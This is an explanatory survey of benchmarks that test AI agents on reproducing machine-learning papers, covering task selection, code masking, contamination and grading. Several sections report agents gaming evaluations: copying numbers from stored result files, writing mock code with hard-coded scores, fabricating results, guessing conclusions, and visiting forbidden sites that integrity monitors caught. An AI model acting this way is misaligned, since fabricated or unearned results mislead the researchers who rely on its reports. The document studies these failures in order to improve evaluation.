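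Salunkhe and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of 3,414 papers from NeurIPS 2025. MiniMax-M2.7, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, read each paper's source text and supplement. It identified the central claim, proposed a match target and used web tools to check whether the code, data and trained weights were available. Anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as unavailable. The model completed these checks for 687 papers. Removing papers without experiments and papers whose materials were unavailable left 620.

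The researchers then estimated the computing time for each match target and selected 200 papers to check by hand. They took nearly equal numbers from the Run, Retrain and Reimplement tiers to measure the success rate in each tier equally well. If they had kept the natural proportions, the final benchmark would have contained only about a dozen papers without code.

Human reviewers opened the evidence for every claim about availability in these 200 papers. They rejected a paper if its materials were inaccessible or if its experiment needed a paid AI service, which would have made the cost hard to control. The team also had another model search the web for code when a paper seemed to have none, because a repository that the first model had missed would put the paper in the wrong tier. They limited each target to 96 H100-hours and replaced three papers that exceeded the limit. Of the final 100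 papers, 34 are in the Run tier and 33 are in each of the other two.

This selection is more careful than a filter by popularity, and it includes papers that EXP-Bench and CORE-Bench would have excluded for lack of code. It is still not a typical sample of machine-learning research. The researchers took papers from several bands of estimated computing time, which raised the median estimate from 3.95 H100-hours among the eligible papers to 14.78 among the 200 selected. Within each band, they took the papers with the lowest estimates first, so all 13 Retrain papers from the lowest band had an estimate of zero hours, meaning that their experiments need practically no GPU time.

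The estimates are uncertain. Only 20 of the final 100 came directly from the paper. The researchers had to work out the rest because authors often don't report how long their experiments took. If an estimate is much too low, the agent may receive too little computing time to succeed.

MiniMax-M2.7 was also one of the four models that Salunkhe and colleagues later tested as agents. Having both roles could in principle have helped it, because a model might select tasks that suit it or misread a paper the same way twice. There is no sign that it benefited, since it came last of the four, and people had also checked the papers before the tests.

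### Generating tasks from figures

Defining a task from a figure is simpler, since authors usually draw one to show a particular result. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) define tasks this way in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, published between 1990 and 2026, on machine learning and its use in other sciences. The researchers needed many tasks because they wanted to train an agent as well as test it, and they set aside 242 for training and 68 for testing.

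Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, converts each paper into tasks. It first finds every plot of results in the main text, along with its caption. It then draws a box around each plot, and a language model checks the box and sends it back for correction if necessary. Finally, the software permanently blanks out the plot in the PDF. The agent has to produce the missing figure by running the experiment behind it, and the judge uses the original as a reference.

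Falck and colleagues inspected every task by hand and discarded bad ones, such as those where part of the plot was still visible or the caption belonged to another figure. Each paper yields one to 13 tasks, with a median of two. The method doesn't need the original code, so it also works for old papers and those without a repository. For the same reason, it doesn't involve running the original experiment to confirm that the figure can be obtained.

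Replica gives the agent 60 minutes and one seventh of a GPU, which is often too little for the original experiment. In that case, the instructions call for the most faithful smaller version that fits. The agent must decide what to cut, such as the size of the model or the number of repetitions, without losing the point of the figure. Replica tests the agent on this decision, whereas in RECLAIM the researchers make it when they choose the configuration that needs the least compute.

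Unlike Starace and colleagues, Falck and colleagues provide no clarifications from a paper's authors, because they regard any paper as an incomplete record of the research behind it and want agents to learn to fill in what is missing. A language model writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim and not details such as the range of an axis. As in PaperBench, the agent does not see the rubric.

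Leaving so much open makes it harder to agree on what counts as a good attempt. Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had a PhD or were close to one to rank several attempts at the same figure. Agreement between two researchers averaged 0.30, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The tasks were probably harder to rank than most, because the team had chosen ones on which two versions of its automatic judge disagreed. Even so, the low agreement suggests that experts differ considerably about which simplifications are acceptable.

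Even with the plot removed, an agent may be able to learn what it showed. The rest of the paper may describe the result, the papers are well known, and the agent has internet access. It could use this information to draw a plausible curve without doing the experiment, which is one reason the judge also examines its code and the record of its work.

Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 invent variations on ten of the papers. For each paper, it wrote one task that tests the same claim on a different dataset or environment, and another that tests a different claim in the same setting. An agent cannot look up the results of these experiments, because nobody has published them. But there is also no original figure to compare its work with, and the researchers acknowledge that they never validated their judge on such tasks.

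## Hiding the source code

Most papers in these benchmarks have public code that produces the published result. An agent that receives all of it only has to get the software running, which is what CORE-Bench tests. To test whether an agent can write an experiment itself, researchers have to withhold code. Some delete parts of the repository, which is called masking. Others forbid the agent to look at the repository, or choose papers with no released code.

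### Removing whole files

For each EXP-Bench task, Kon and colleagues list the files that the agent must not see, such as the README and the scripts that run the experiment. A program makes a fresh copy of the repository for each agent, so no agent inherits another's changes. It then removes the listed files with commands in Git, the software that records a repository's history. It also goes through submodules, which are separate repositories nested inside the main one.

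The remaining code can contain much of what the agent needs. In the HEAL task, for example, the agent had to rewrite the script that tests the detector under noise. Like the original, its version calls `load_saved_model` to load the detector and `eval_final_results` to calculate the accuracy scores. Both functions were still in the repository, so the agent only had to call them in the right order with the right noise settings. Another masked file might contain an entire method, so the number of masked files is a poor measure of how much code the agent has to write.

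Removing the README hides the commands that run the experiment, but it can also hide legitimate help, such as which packages to install. The agent may then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to plan or program an experiment.

A list of files is also easy to get wrong. Besides the misplaced path described earlier, Kon and colleagues found a list that named a file that wasn't in the repository. Builders could catch such errors by running the original command after masking and checking that it fails.

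### Removing single functions

AutoExperiment includes a check of this kind. Kim and colleagues choose Python functions that implement an experiment's core logic and replace the code inside each with `NotImplementedError`, a standard error that stops the program. A masked function looks roughly like this (the name is invented):

```
def exposure_loss(scores, groups):
    raise NotImplementedError
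```

The function's name, its inputs and the code that calls it stay visible. Kim and colleagues keep a function in the benchmark only if masking it causes an error. This confirms that the experiment uses the function, but not that the function affects the result. Masking a function that only prints a progress message would also cause an error, so the researchers still have to judge which functions matter.

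The masked functions average 26.3 lines and 15.9 calls to other functions, some in the same repository and some in Python's standard library. Even with five functions missing, the agent has to write only about 130 lines.

The number of possible tasks follows from the number of functions in each paper. If a paper has *k* functions that they can mask and they remove *n* of them, the number of possible tasks is

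C(*k*, *n*) = *k*! / (*n*! (*k* − *n*)!)

where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. One of the four papers, on making text-to-image generation more inclusive, has 23 such functions. Removing two of them gives 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 possible pairs. The other papers have 33, 14 and 15 functions.

The total for each *n* is the sum over the four papers, because a task that combines functions from different repositories makes no sense. Most of the 3,570 possible pairs among all 85 functions would be such combinations. The table gives the published totals and a breakdown by paper calculated from the formula.

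| Functions removed | Paper with 23 | Paper with 33 | Paper with 14 | Paper with 15 | Total tasks | Share from the paper with 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 33 | 14 | 15 | 85 | 39% |
| 2 | 253 | 528 | 91 | 105 | 977 | 54% |
| 3 | 1,771 | 5,456 | 364 | 455 | 8,046 | 68% |
| 4 | 8,855 | 40,920 | 1,001 | 1,365 | 52,141 | 78% |
| 5 | 33,649 | 237,336 | 2,002 | 3,003 | 275,990 | 86% |

As the last column shows, the paper with 33 functions, a study of how to guide models with explanations, supplies 39% of the tasks with one function missing but 86% of those with five missing. Kim and colleagues randomly picked which tasks to run. If they drew from the whole pool, the harder settings mostly test agents on a single paper, and a drop in the score from one missing function to five could partly reflect that paper's larger share of the tasks. Drawing equal numbers from each paper would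 avoid this.

The tasks also overlap heavily, because all 275,990 tasks with five missing functions draw on the same 85 functions. If 86 of the 100 tasks in a test came from the largest paper, each of that paper's functions would be missing in about 13 of them. A function that no agent can write would make 15% of the paper's five-function tasks impossible, compared with 3% of its one-function tasks.

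Finally, the number of missing functions is a useful control for difficulty, but it changes how many results the agent has to match as well as how much code it has to write. Each task includes the experiments that depend on any of its missing functions, and the agent passes only if all their results match. The average number of these experiments rises from 6.08 with one function missing to 11.55 with five.

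### How much the remaining code gives away

Agents hardly need the paper when only one function is missing. Kim and colleagues tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without access to the text. It solved 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without, a difference of one task in 85. When they examined the errors, they found that the agent could often infer what a function should do from other functions in the repository, and that agents tended to imitate the style of the surrounding code more than they followed the paper. The paper mattered more as they removed more code, and the agent failed completely without the paper when four functions were missing.

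*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different design. Its 100 tasks come from 36 natural language processing papers published in 2024, and each requires the agent to write one function. The agent gets a description of the function's inputs and outputs, the passage of the paper that explains the algorithm, and the rest of the repository. It can also consult the full paper and the works cited in it.

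Xiang and colleagues compared several levels of help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of the 100 tasks with only the description and the passage, and 5 when it could also search the rest of the paper and the cited literature. When it could instead search the repository and the web and run its code, it solved 32, and with all of these resources it solved 39. The ability to test code probably accounts for some of the gain, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the repository. But the model's code also used far more of the helper functions that the original used. For helpers in the same file, the share rose from 9% with the least help to 78% with the most.

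Hidden code can also contain information that an agent cannot infer. Xiang and colleagues compared every hidden function with the paper's description and noted what the description omitted or contradicted. The omissions included hyperparameters, protection against division by zero, how to split the data and when to stop training. The researchers then gave these notes to three models. With the notes, DeepSeek-V3 solved 47 tasks instead of 22, GPT-4o-mini solved five more and o3-mini solved four more.

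Some of the omitted details appear elsewhere in the paper, so a more thorough agent could have found them. Others exist only in the code. When a task depends on one of those, an agent can write a reasonable version of the method and still fail. A benchmark that counts only matching outputs will score this as the agent's failure, even though the fault lies with the paper or the task.

Xiang and colleagues also changed the repositories before hiding anything. They moved each algorithm into a separate function and removed all randomness so that they could compare the agent's output with the original's on ten test cases. Preparing one paper took about 12 hours. The rewriting makes grading cleaner, but it also fixes where the algorithm begins and ends, which a researcher working from the paper would have to decide.

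### Withholding all the code

PaperBench (Starace et al.) forbids agents from even viewing the original authors' repository, in order to test whether they can write an experiment from scratch. Agents can still install general-purpose libraries, download datasets and read about related methods online.

Without the code, agents have to get the details from the paper, so Starace and colleagues selected only papers that seemed detailed enough to replicate from the text. They screened papers with GPT-4o, then read the candidates themselves. Clarifications from each paper's authors, described earlier, fill many of the remaining gaps. An agent in PaperBench is therefore less likely to fail because of an unmentioned setting than someone replicating an ordinary paper without help.

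This form of hiding works only if the agent obeys the rule, because the original code can usually be found with a web search. Starace and colleagues applied the same rule to the machine-learning PhD students and graduates they hired for comparison. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT but were not allowed to visit the forbidden sites.

### Papers without released code

Salunkhe and colleagues argue that a benchmark limited to papers with working public code cannot show what happens with papers that lack it. RECLAIM therefore takes each paper with whatever code and weights its authors released, which gives three tiers: code and weights (Run), code without weights (Retrain) and no code (Reimplement). The datasets are public in all three.

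This design avoids masking errors because the researchers delete nothing. The missing materials are also the ones a researcher would lack in practice. But the accuracy of the tiers depends on how well the researchers search for released materials. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 19.5% of papers from three 2024 conferences linked to a GitHub repository in their abstracts. They also searched the body of each paper and its supplement, and placed 77% of the papers they checked in the two tiers with code. The two figures describe different conferences, but a search limited to abstracts would clearly put many papers in the wrong tier. A paper can also change tier if its authors publish their code later.

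The main drawback is that papers without code may also differ from the others in other ways. For example, their descriptions of the method may be less complete, or their experiments may be harder to run. These differences could explain part of the gap when agents do worse in the Reimplement tier. Masking avoids this problem if researchers compare the same papers with more and less code removed. RECLAIM could separate the effect of missing code from the effect of these other differences by hiding the code of some Run papers and testing agents on both versions.

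### Answers left in the repository

Git keeps earlier versions of a project, so an agent may be able to restore a deleted script with a single command. Kon and colleagues forbid agents to open earlier versions or switch to other branches (parallel versions of the project). They would hardly need this rule if they had deleted the history, so the old files are presumably still there. Saving the masked folder as a new repository without the history would be safer. The judge could still see what the agent changed, because that requires only the starting version. But an agent with web access could still download the public repository.

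Documentation is harder to remove completely. Kon and colleagues delete the README, but comments, configuration files and example scripts can contain the same commands and settings. Deleting all of these would often make the remaining code unusable.

An agent could also adapt scripts for similar experiments. In icefall, for instance, the researchers removed the files for the yesno example but left code for training other speech recognisers. Benchmark designers can make this harder by removing more code, as Kim and colleagues do when they mask several functions at once. Adapting existing scripts is sensible, and researchers do it routinely, so it is a leak only if the benchmark is supposed to test whether the agent can build the method from its description.

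Some repositories also include result files from earlier runs. An agent can open one of these files and report the number without running anything, a shortcut that Nadgir and colleagues also found in CORE-Bench. Salunkhe and colleagues recorded this as the main failure in 9 of 400 runs. None of the 9 were in the Reimplement tier, where the original authors had released no code.

Benchmark builders can delete result files in advance, but they have to recognise those files and keep any saved output that an experiment needs from an earlier stage. Trained weights are a borderline case because they let an agent skip training, which is why RECLAIM has separate Run and Retrain tiers. Salunkhe and colleagues leave the released files in place and trace each reported number to the run that produced it. They give copied numbers a score of zero, but this works only if the grader notices the copying.

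### Answers in the paper and on the web

The paper usually contains the result the agent has to reproduce. In both PaperBench and RECLAIM, the agent can read that result in the paper, so the graders have to check how the agent got its own.

Deleting the numbers, as Kim and colleagues do, makes copying harder, but it also removes one way to find mistakes. Salunkhe and colleagues found that when successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much computing time. An agent in AutoExperiment can tell that its code runs, but it has no published value to check its output against. Withholding the whole paper, as in EXP-Bench, removes this check as well.

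Agents usually need the internet to download packages and data, but the papers and their code are also online. PaperBench has a blacklist of websites for each paper. After a run, a simple program searches the agent's log for the blacklisted addresses and shows the surrounding lines to a human reviewer. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) this way.

The true number of violations could be higher, because a text search finds only listed addresses that appear in the log. It would miss a copy of the code on an unlisted site. Blocking the sites in advance would prevent some violations, but code is often hosted on the same website as datasets and packages that the agent is allowed to use.

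EXP-Bench seems more exposed, because Kon and colleagues don't list reading the original script on GitHub's website as a separate violation for their monitor to detect. The HEAL task directs the agent to an online dataset, so at least some agents need web access. Xiang and colleagues' agents could also search the web, but they rarely did. The non-reasoning models searched an average of 16.8 times across all 100 tasks, and the reasoning models never searched.

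### Answers in the model's training data

None of these measures helps if the model saw the code during training. This problem, called contamination, is hard to detect because a model can write a function from memory without any lookup appearing in its log.

How researchers choose papers can make contamination more likely. Kon and colleagues favoured popular repositories, which people copy and discuss more often. Kim and colleagues required well-maintained code and papers that others had already replicated, so a second version of the experiment may also be public. The obscure repositories in SUPER are probably less prone to contamination.

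Almost all the papers in PaperBench also have public code. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought this most likely did not affect the models of the time because the papers were so recent, but they warned that that could change. Their reasoning does not hold for models trained since then. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that all four models they tested are newer than the papers in RECLAIM and may have trained on the released code.

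An agent that remembered the original authors' code would not always be able to reproduce their experiments. Starace and colleagues found that the authors' repositories often cover only part of the paper or contain bugs, and that they lack the script PaperBench requires for rerunning the experiments. In RECLAIM, the computers seldom match those the original authors used, so a remembered setup often fails. But Salunkhe and colleagues concede that an agent would get full credit for a fix it remembered.

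Neither team measures how much contamination raises the scores. The AutoExperiment results from runs without the paper don't settle the question, since an agent could have remembered the missing function or worked it out from the rest of the code. Kim and colleagues' error analysis supports the idea that agents worked it out, but they don't report a test that rules out memory. One such test would compare agents' scores on similarly difficult tasks from code published before and after the model's training ended.

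Contamination is more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so it does not explain why the agents tested in 2025 did badly. It does make progress harder to judge, because a newer model may score higher on PaperBench if it is better at replicating papers, has seen more of the code, or both.

Benchmark builders have tried several countermeasures:

- Choosing recent papers helps until developers train new models on them. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from new conference papers, but scores from different years will then come from different tasks.
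- Choosing papers without released code lowers the risk that the model has seen the authors' version, though it may know similar methods or someone else's version.
- Rewriting the code, as Xiang and colleagues do, means that a remembered function may not fit the new repository. A model could still remember the algorithm and adapt it.
- Changing the experiment, as Falck and colleagues do for ten papers, makes a remembered result useless, at the cost of the reference answer.

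Publishing a benchmark creates a new source of contamination, because future models may train on it. Kon and colleagues have put the complete EXP-Bench dataset online, including the expected answers. Salunkhe and colleagues have published the record of every graded run. That record includes the 13 successful runs from the Reimplement tier, so there is now public code that reproduces results from papers whose authors never released any. Publishing this material also lets other researchers check the grading. Starace and colleagues keep an additional set of papers private, which avoids the contamination risk but prevents outsiders from checking those tasks.

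## Grading design, setup, execution and conclusion separately

An agent that finishes a task in EXP-Bench produces a written design, a modified repository and a conclusion. Kon and colleagues grade each of these separately, rerun the code in a clean container, and count the tasks on which the agent passed several of these checks together. The separate scores help locate an agent's mistakes, and the combined scores better indicate whether it completed the experiment.

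### What each score counts

| Score | Definition | What the grader receives | Result for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (design) | Share of the reference design variables that the agent identified | The agent's design and the reference list | 0 to 100% |
| I (setup, or implementation) | Share of the required code steps that the agent carried out | A diff of the agent's changes, the required steps and the original scripts | 0 to 100% |
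| E (execution) | Whether the code runs and produces the expected outputs | The agent's code, in a clean container | Pass or fail |
| C (conclusion) | Whether the agent's conclusion agrees with the expected one | The two conclusions | Correct or incorrect |

The integrity monitor checks the agent's log before any grading. If the run passes, the LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades the design and the conclusion together in one prompt and the setup in another. Kon and colleagues run the code last, which takes so long that they did it for only some of the runs that had passed the monitor. When a log or diff is too long for o3-mini to read at once, they feed it in pieces and carry the findings from each piece to the next. Their released code keeps judging separate from running the agent, so another team can regrade stored work with a different judge.

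The prompts in the paper's appendix give the judge the agent's text and the reference answers for the design and the conclusion, but not the research question, the code or the results. Without the question, the judge can hardly assess whether a design would answer it, though the paper describes this step as a check of conceptual soundness as well as agreement with the reference.

The design prompt is also ambiguous about the denominator. Under it, the judge counts how many items in the agent's design match the reference and returns "the percentage of correct items". Suppose the reference has four variables and the agent lists those four plus four others. The score is 100% if the judge divides by the length of the reference list and 50% if it divides by the length of the agent's. The paper defines D as the share of design criteria met, which implies 100%.

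E is the least clearly defined of the four. The appendix includes the prompts for the monitor and for D, I and C, but no procedure for E, and Kon and colleagues don't specify how close an output must be to the expected one. They warn that incorrect code can pass, so "expected outputs" probably refers to the kind of file or number produced rather than its value.

### Combining the scores

A conjunctive score is the share of tasks that meet several criteria at once. EXP-Bench has four main ones:

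- I·E counts tasks on which the code is both suitable for the experiment and able to run.
- C·D counts tasks on which both the conclusion and the design are correct.
- All✓ counts tasks with a fully correct design, setup and conclusion.
- All·E✓ also requires the code to run.

For task *i*, let *d* and *s* be the shares of design variables and code steps that the agent got right, and let *c* and *e* be 1 if the conclusion is correct and the code runs, and 0 otherwise. If the graders score *N* tasks and run the code for *M* of them, then

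D = (1/*N*) Σ *dᵢ*

All✓ = (1/*N*) × (number of tasks with *dᵢ* = *sᵢ* = *cᵢ* = 1)

All·E✓ = (1/*M*) × (number of executed tasks with *dᵢ* = *sᵢ* = *cᵢ* = *eᵢ* = 1)

I and C are averages like D, and E is an average over the *M* executed tasks.

I·E is not the product of I and E. On tasks about probabilistic methods, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on I and 100% on E, yet 0% on I·E. Kon and colleagues don't give the pass mark for I, but this result suggests that the agent needs every required step to pass.

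### An invented example

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and the graders run the code for all of them:

| Task | D | I | E | C | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | Pass | Incorrect | The agent misread its own results |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | Pass | Correct | The code lacks two of five required steps |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | Pass | Correct | The design leaves out half the variables |
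| 4 | 100% | 100% | Fail | Correct | The code needs a package that the clean container lacks |
| Average | 87.5% | 90% | 75% | 75% | |

Every task has a fault, so All·E✓ is zero even though the averages look respectable. I·E is 50% (tasks 1 and 3), and so is C·D (tasks 2 and 4). All✓ is 25%, because only task 4 has a correct design, setup and conclusion.

Suppose a second agent does three tasks perfectly and gets everything wrong on the fourth. It averages 75% on each of the four scores, the same as the first agent on two and lower on the other two. But its All·E✓ is also 75%, so a researcher who needs finished experiments should prefer it.

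### The results from 2025

Kon and colleagues tested five models under OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for software agents. They also tested two of those models under IterativeAgent, a PaperBench scaffold designed to keep agents from stopping early. All figures are percentages, except the number of runs executed.

| Scaffold and model | D | I | C | All✓ | Runs executed | E | I·E | All·E✓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
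| OpenHands, o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 420 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 235 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 56 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 237 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 140 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.4 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 111 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
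| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 215 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best agents got about a fifth of the design variables right, a fifth to a third of the code steps, and about a fifth of the conclusions. They almost never got everything right on the same task. Kon and colleagues kept the 0.5% as their headline figure when they published the paper at ICLR in 2026. The models were all released in 2024 or early 2025, so these results are out of date.

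The highest scores represent very few tasks. Based on the percentages, which the appendix breaks down by field, the 1.4% for o3-mini comes to six tasks and the 0.5% to two, one on causality and one on generative models. The 0.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single task, and one more success would have moved it to first place.

o3-mini had three roles in this benchmark. It extracted the research questions from the papers, judged the answers and powered the top-ranked agent. Kon and colleagues don't test whether this helped it. The agent's clearest lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on C, which depends entirely on the judge, and it was well behind on E.

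### Columns with different denominators

The E, I·E and All·E✓ columns cover only the runs whose code Kon and colleagues executed, and that number varies from 56 to 420. Nova Pro under OpenHands has a higher execution pass rate than o3-mini, but its 26.8% is 15 of 56 runs, while o3-mini's 15.0% is 63 of 420. The executed runs are also not a random sample, since they exclude every run that failed the monitor.

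The different denominators also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet under OpenHands scored higher on the stricter measure, All·E✓ (3.0%), than on All✓ (2.0%) in reinforcement-learning tasks, where a program learns by trial and error. Adding a requirement can't increase the number of successes, but it can reduce the number of tasks they are divided by. The percentages fit a single successful task in both columns, divided by 51 graded tasks for All✓ and 33 executed tasks for All·E✓ (1/51 = 2.0%, 1/33 = 3.0%).

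Kon and colleagues also show how the average falls as they add criteria, using only the runs they executed:

| Criteria | Score |
|---|---|
| Monitor | 20.6% |
| Monitor, design, conclusion | 3.7% |
| Monitor, design, conclusion, setup | 0.4% |
| Monitor, design, conclusion, setup, execution | 0.2% |

The last figure matches the main results, where three of the 1,414 executed runs (0.2%) were complete successes. The 20.6% is harder to explain. It can't be the share of these runs that passed the monitor, because the researchers had already discarded the runs that failed it. It also can't be the pass rate for all runs, because seven combinations of model and scaffold on 461 tasks make at most 3,227 runs, and the 1,414 executed runs are already 44% of that.

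The appendix repeats the comparison for every agent without defining the figure. Kon and colleagues call it "an average score", so it may average the partial marks for design, setup and conclusion, which are close to that figure for most of the OpenHands agents. If so, the fall from 20.6% to 3.7% is partly due to switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing grading. The later steps are easier to interpret, though the last one removes only two or three runs.

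### Correct conclusions without evidence

An agent can reach the expected conclusion without doing the experiment. Many EXP-Bench questions ask whether a method works, and since researchers mostly publish methods that do, "yes" is a good guess. The method description can also reveal the answer, as in the HEAL task. The judge compares only the wording of the agent's conclusion with that of the expected one, so it can't tell whether the agent guessed or got its answer from the experiment.

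The three tasks on probabilistic methods are an extreme case. Under OpenHands, Nova Pro completed 11% of the required code steps and scored 0% on execution, but got two of the three conclusions right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 86% of the steps and its code passed every execution check, but it got none of the conclusions right. Three tasks are far too few to compare the models, but they show that an agent can score higher on C despite doing less of the experiment.

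Kon and colleagues found the same problem more widely among agents running under OpenHands, which often gave plausible answers without running the experiment and still earned high partial scores. In *MLR-Bench*, which tests agents on open-ended machine-learning research, coding agents also produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, even though language models were good at writing coherent ideas and well-structured papers.

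Combining C with D helps less than Kon and colleagues suggest when they argue that C·D filters out conclusions that don't rest on a valid design. A design is only a plan, and an agent can write a good one, skip the experiment and guess the answer. To catch this, the judge would also need the agent's result files, so that it could check whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Mock code that passes the execution check

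Code that doesn't perform the experiment can still run. Take a script that is supposed to train a network and save its accuracy:

```
accuracy = 0.91   # placeholder
save_results({"accuracy": accuracy})
```

This script finishes without an error and creates a results file, so it would pass an execution check that requires only a completed run and a file of the right type. In the HEAL task, the agent's second file similarly created result files with hard-coded scores. Without the monitor, those files would probably have appeared in the clean container too, and the run might have passed.

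I·E is meant to exclude such cases, and it is a better combination than C·D because the setup judge reads the code. For example, under OpenHands, 26.8% of Nova Pro's executed runs passed E, but none passed I·E. Some of those runs may have contained most of the required steps, since I·E seems to allow no omissions.

Execution checks can also fail code that produced correct results. An agent may install a package by hand without listing it as a dependency, so that its experiment runs in its own container but not in a clean one. This is still a fault, because other researchers couldn't rerun the experiment either.

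### Valid alternative designs

EXP-Bench compares each agent's work with one reference design and one reference implementation. The setup judge's prompt includes an instruction to focus on the intent behind each step, which gives the judge some freedom. The design prompt has no such instruction, so an agent that answers the question with a different but equally good set of variables will probably lose points.

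Kon and colleagues count unrequested additions to a design as errors, such as when an agent included ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, that wasn't in the reference design. They take such additions as a sign that agents can't separate the essential parts of an experiment from incidental details. That may often be true, but a researcher might also add a second network to test whether a result generalises, and the judge can't recognise this because it doesn't have the research question.

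Grading against a single reference is easier to defend in EXP-Bench than in an open-ended test, because the method description and instructions already narrow the choices, often to specific settings. Most agents that follow them should end up close to the reference. Valid alternatives are also unlikely to explain most of the low D scores, since omitted variables were among the most common design errors. Such alternatives could matter more for stronger agents, which omit less and propose more designs of their own.

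Nobody seems to have measured how many EXP-Bench designs lost points unfairly, but a benchmark from another field shows that grading errors can have a large effect on scores. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, programs that collect data and convert it into a usable form. The corrections stopped the grading script from rejecting correct outputs and removed 30 columns of data with unreliable reference answers. With the same scaffold, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.66% before the corrections and 32.51% after them.

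Grading the structure of a design separately from its details can reduce the problem. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), the judge first grades structure, ignoring the names of datasets, baselines and metrics. If the reference uses the dataset ScanNet++ and the agent chooses S3DIS, the agent still gets full marks for structure, because both contain 3D indoor scenes. It loses points only in a second section, which checks the exact choices. Readers can then see whether the agent planned badly or just chose differently.

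Another solution is to claim less about what the score measures. For *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted 40 EXP-Bench tasks so that agents only write a design, which they discuss with a simulated researcher. The researchers used the released judge but called the resulting score "reference coverage" and stated that it doesn't measure successful execution or reproduction. This is a more accurate name for D than "design correctness". They also graded each design several times, averaged the results, and left out tasks whose question and reference answer didn't match.

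### Conclusions that differ from the paper's

An agent may also have good reasons to disagree with the paper. With 40 minutes per task, it may have to train a model for less time than the original authors did, and the expected advantage may not appear. The outcome may vary between runs. The paper may also be wrong, which could explain some of the 93 papers that Raff failed to replicate.

In each of these cases, the judge would mark the conclusion as incorrect if an agent honestly reported what it found, but would give full marks to an agent that repeated the paper's claim against its own evidence. Training agents on this score would reward the wrong behaviour, which is a practical concern because Kon and colleagues propose using the EXP-Bench dataset for reinforcement learning.

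The risk is smaller for tasks where the researchers confirmed the expected result by running the original code. An agent that reaches a different conclusion on these tasks is more likely to have made a mistake or lacked computing time.

C covers both whether the agent obtained the paper's result, which matters for reproduction, and whether its conclusion follows from its own data, which matters for judging it as an experimenter. These would be better graded separately, because an agent that runs a sound experiment and reports that the effect did not appear should fail the first and pass the second.

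### The case for conjunctive scores and its limits

Kon and colleagues argue for conjunctive scores partly because each criterion makes up for a weakness in another. For example, mock code that runs still fails I·E. They also found that C and E varied widely alone, while combinations such as C·D and I·E varied much less. They take this to mean that the combined scores are more reliable.

The argument about weaknesses is convincing. An experiment with a missing control, code that doesn't run or an unsupported conclusion isn't finished, and a good average shouldn't hide that. The argument about stability is weaker, because scores close to zero have little room to vary. If every agent fails every task, the score is stable but can't be used to compare agents.

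In 2025, EXP-Bench ranked agents by All·E✓ and broke ties with C, the conclusion score, which Kon and colleagues considered unreliable on its own. Five of the seven combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.0% on both All✓ and All·E✓, so C decided most of the ranking. Nova Pro under OpenHands came third because of its conclusions, although none of its executed runs had both suitable and working code.

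Strict scores also exaggerate small errors. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each of a task's roughly 28 items right would complete only 24% of tasks without a mistake (0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24). Grading errors have the same effect. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of items, an agent that made no mistakes would pass only 57% of tasks (0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57). Real errors tend to occur together, so these figures are only illustrations.

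The items also count equally, regardless of importance. One of the 14 steps in the HEAL task is to save pictures of the detections at intervals. An agent that skipped only this step would score 93% on I and could still answer the research question, but it would fail All✓. An agent that only forgot to load the trained model would get the same scores, even though its experiment would be worthless.

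The very low combined scores are weaker evidence than they seem that complete experiments are especially difficult. o3-mini's average scores for D, I and C were 18.4%, 20.3% and 21.0%. If full marks on the three parts were unrelated, it would have achieved all three together on at most 0.8% of tasks, the product of the averages. It actually did so on 1.4%. Its poor performance on each part is enough to explain why it almost never got all three right.

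## Grading by rubric

PaperBench gives agents credit for each part of a paper that they rebuild, unlike EXP-Bench, which uses all-or-nothing scores. The final PaperBench score is a weighted average of scores on many small criteria.

### PaperBench's tree of criteria

Each PaperBench rubric is a tree. The root is a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Branches divide it into narrower requirements and end in "leaves", which are single criteria that a submission either meets or fails. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. One leaf requires a network that sorts its input rewards into 32 bins.

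Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who agreed to help. The team concedes that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

The 8,316 leaves are of three types, and the judge sees different files for each. The counts below are sums over the 20 rubrics.

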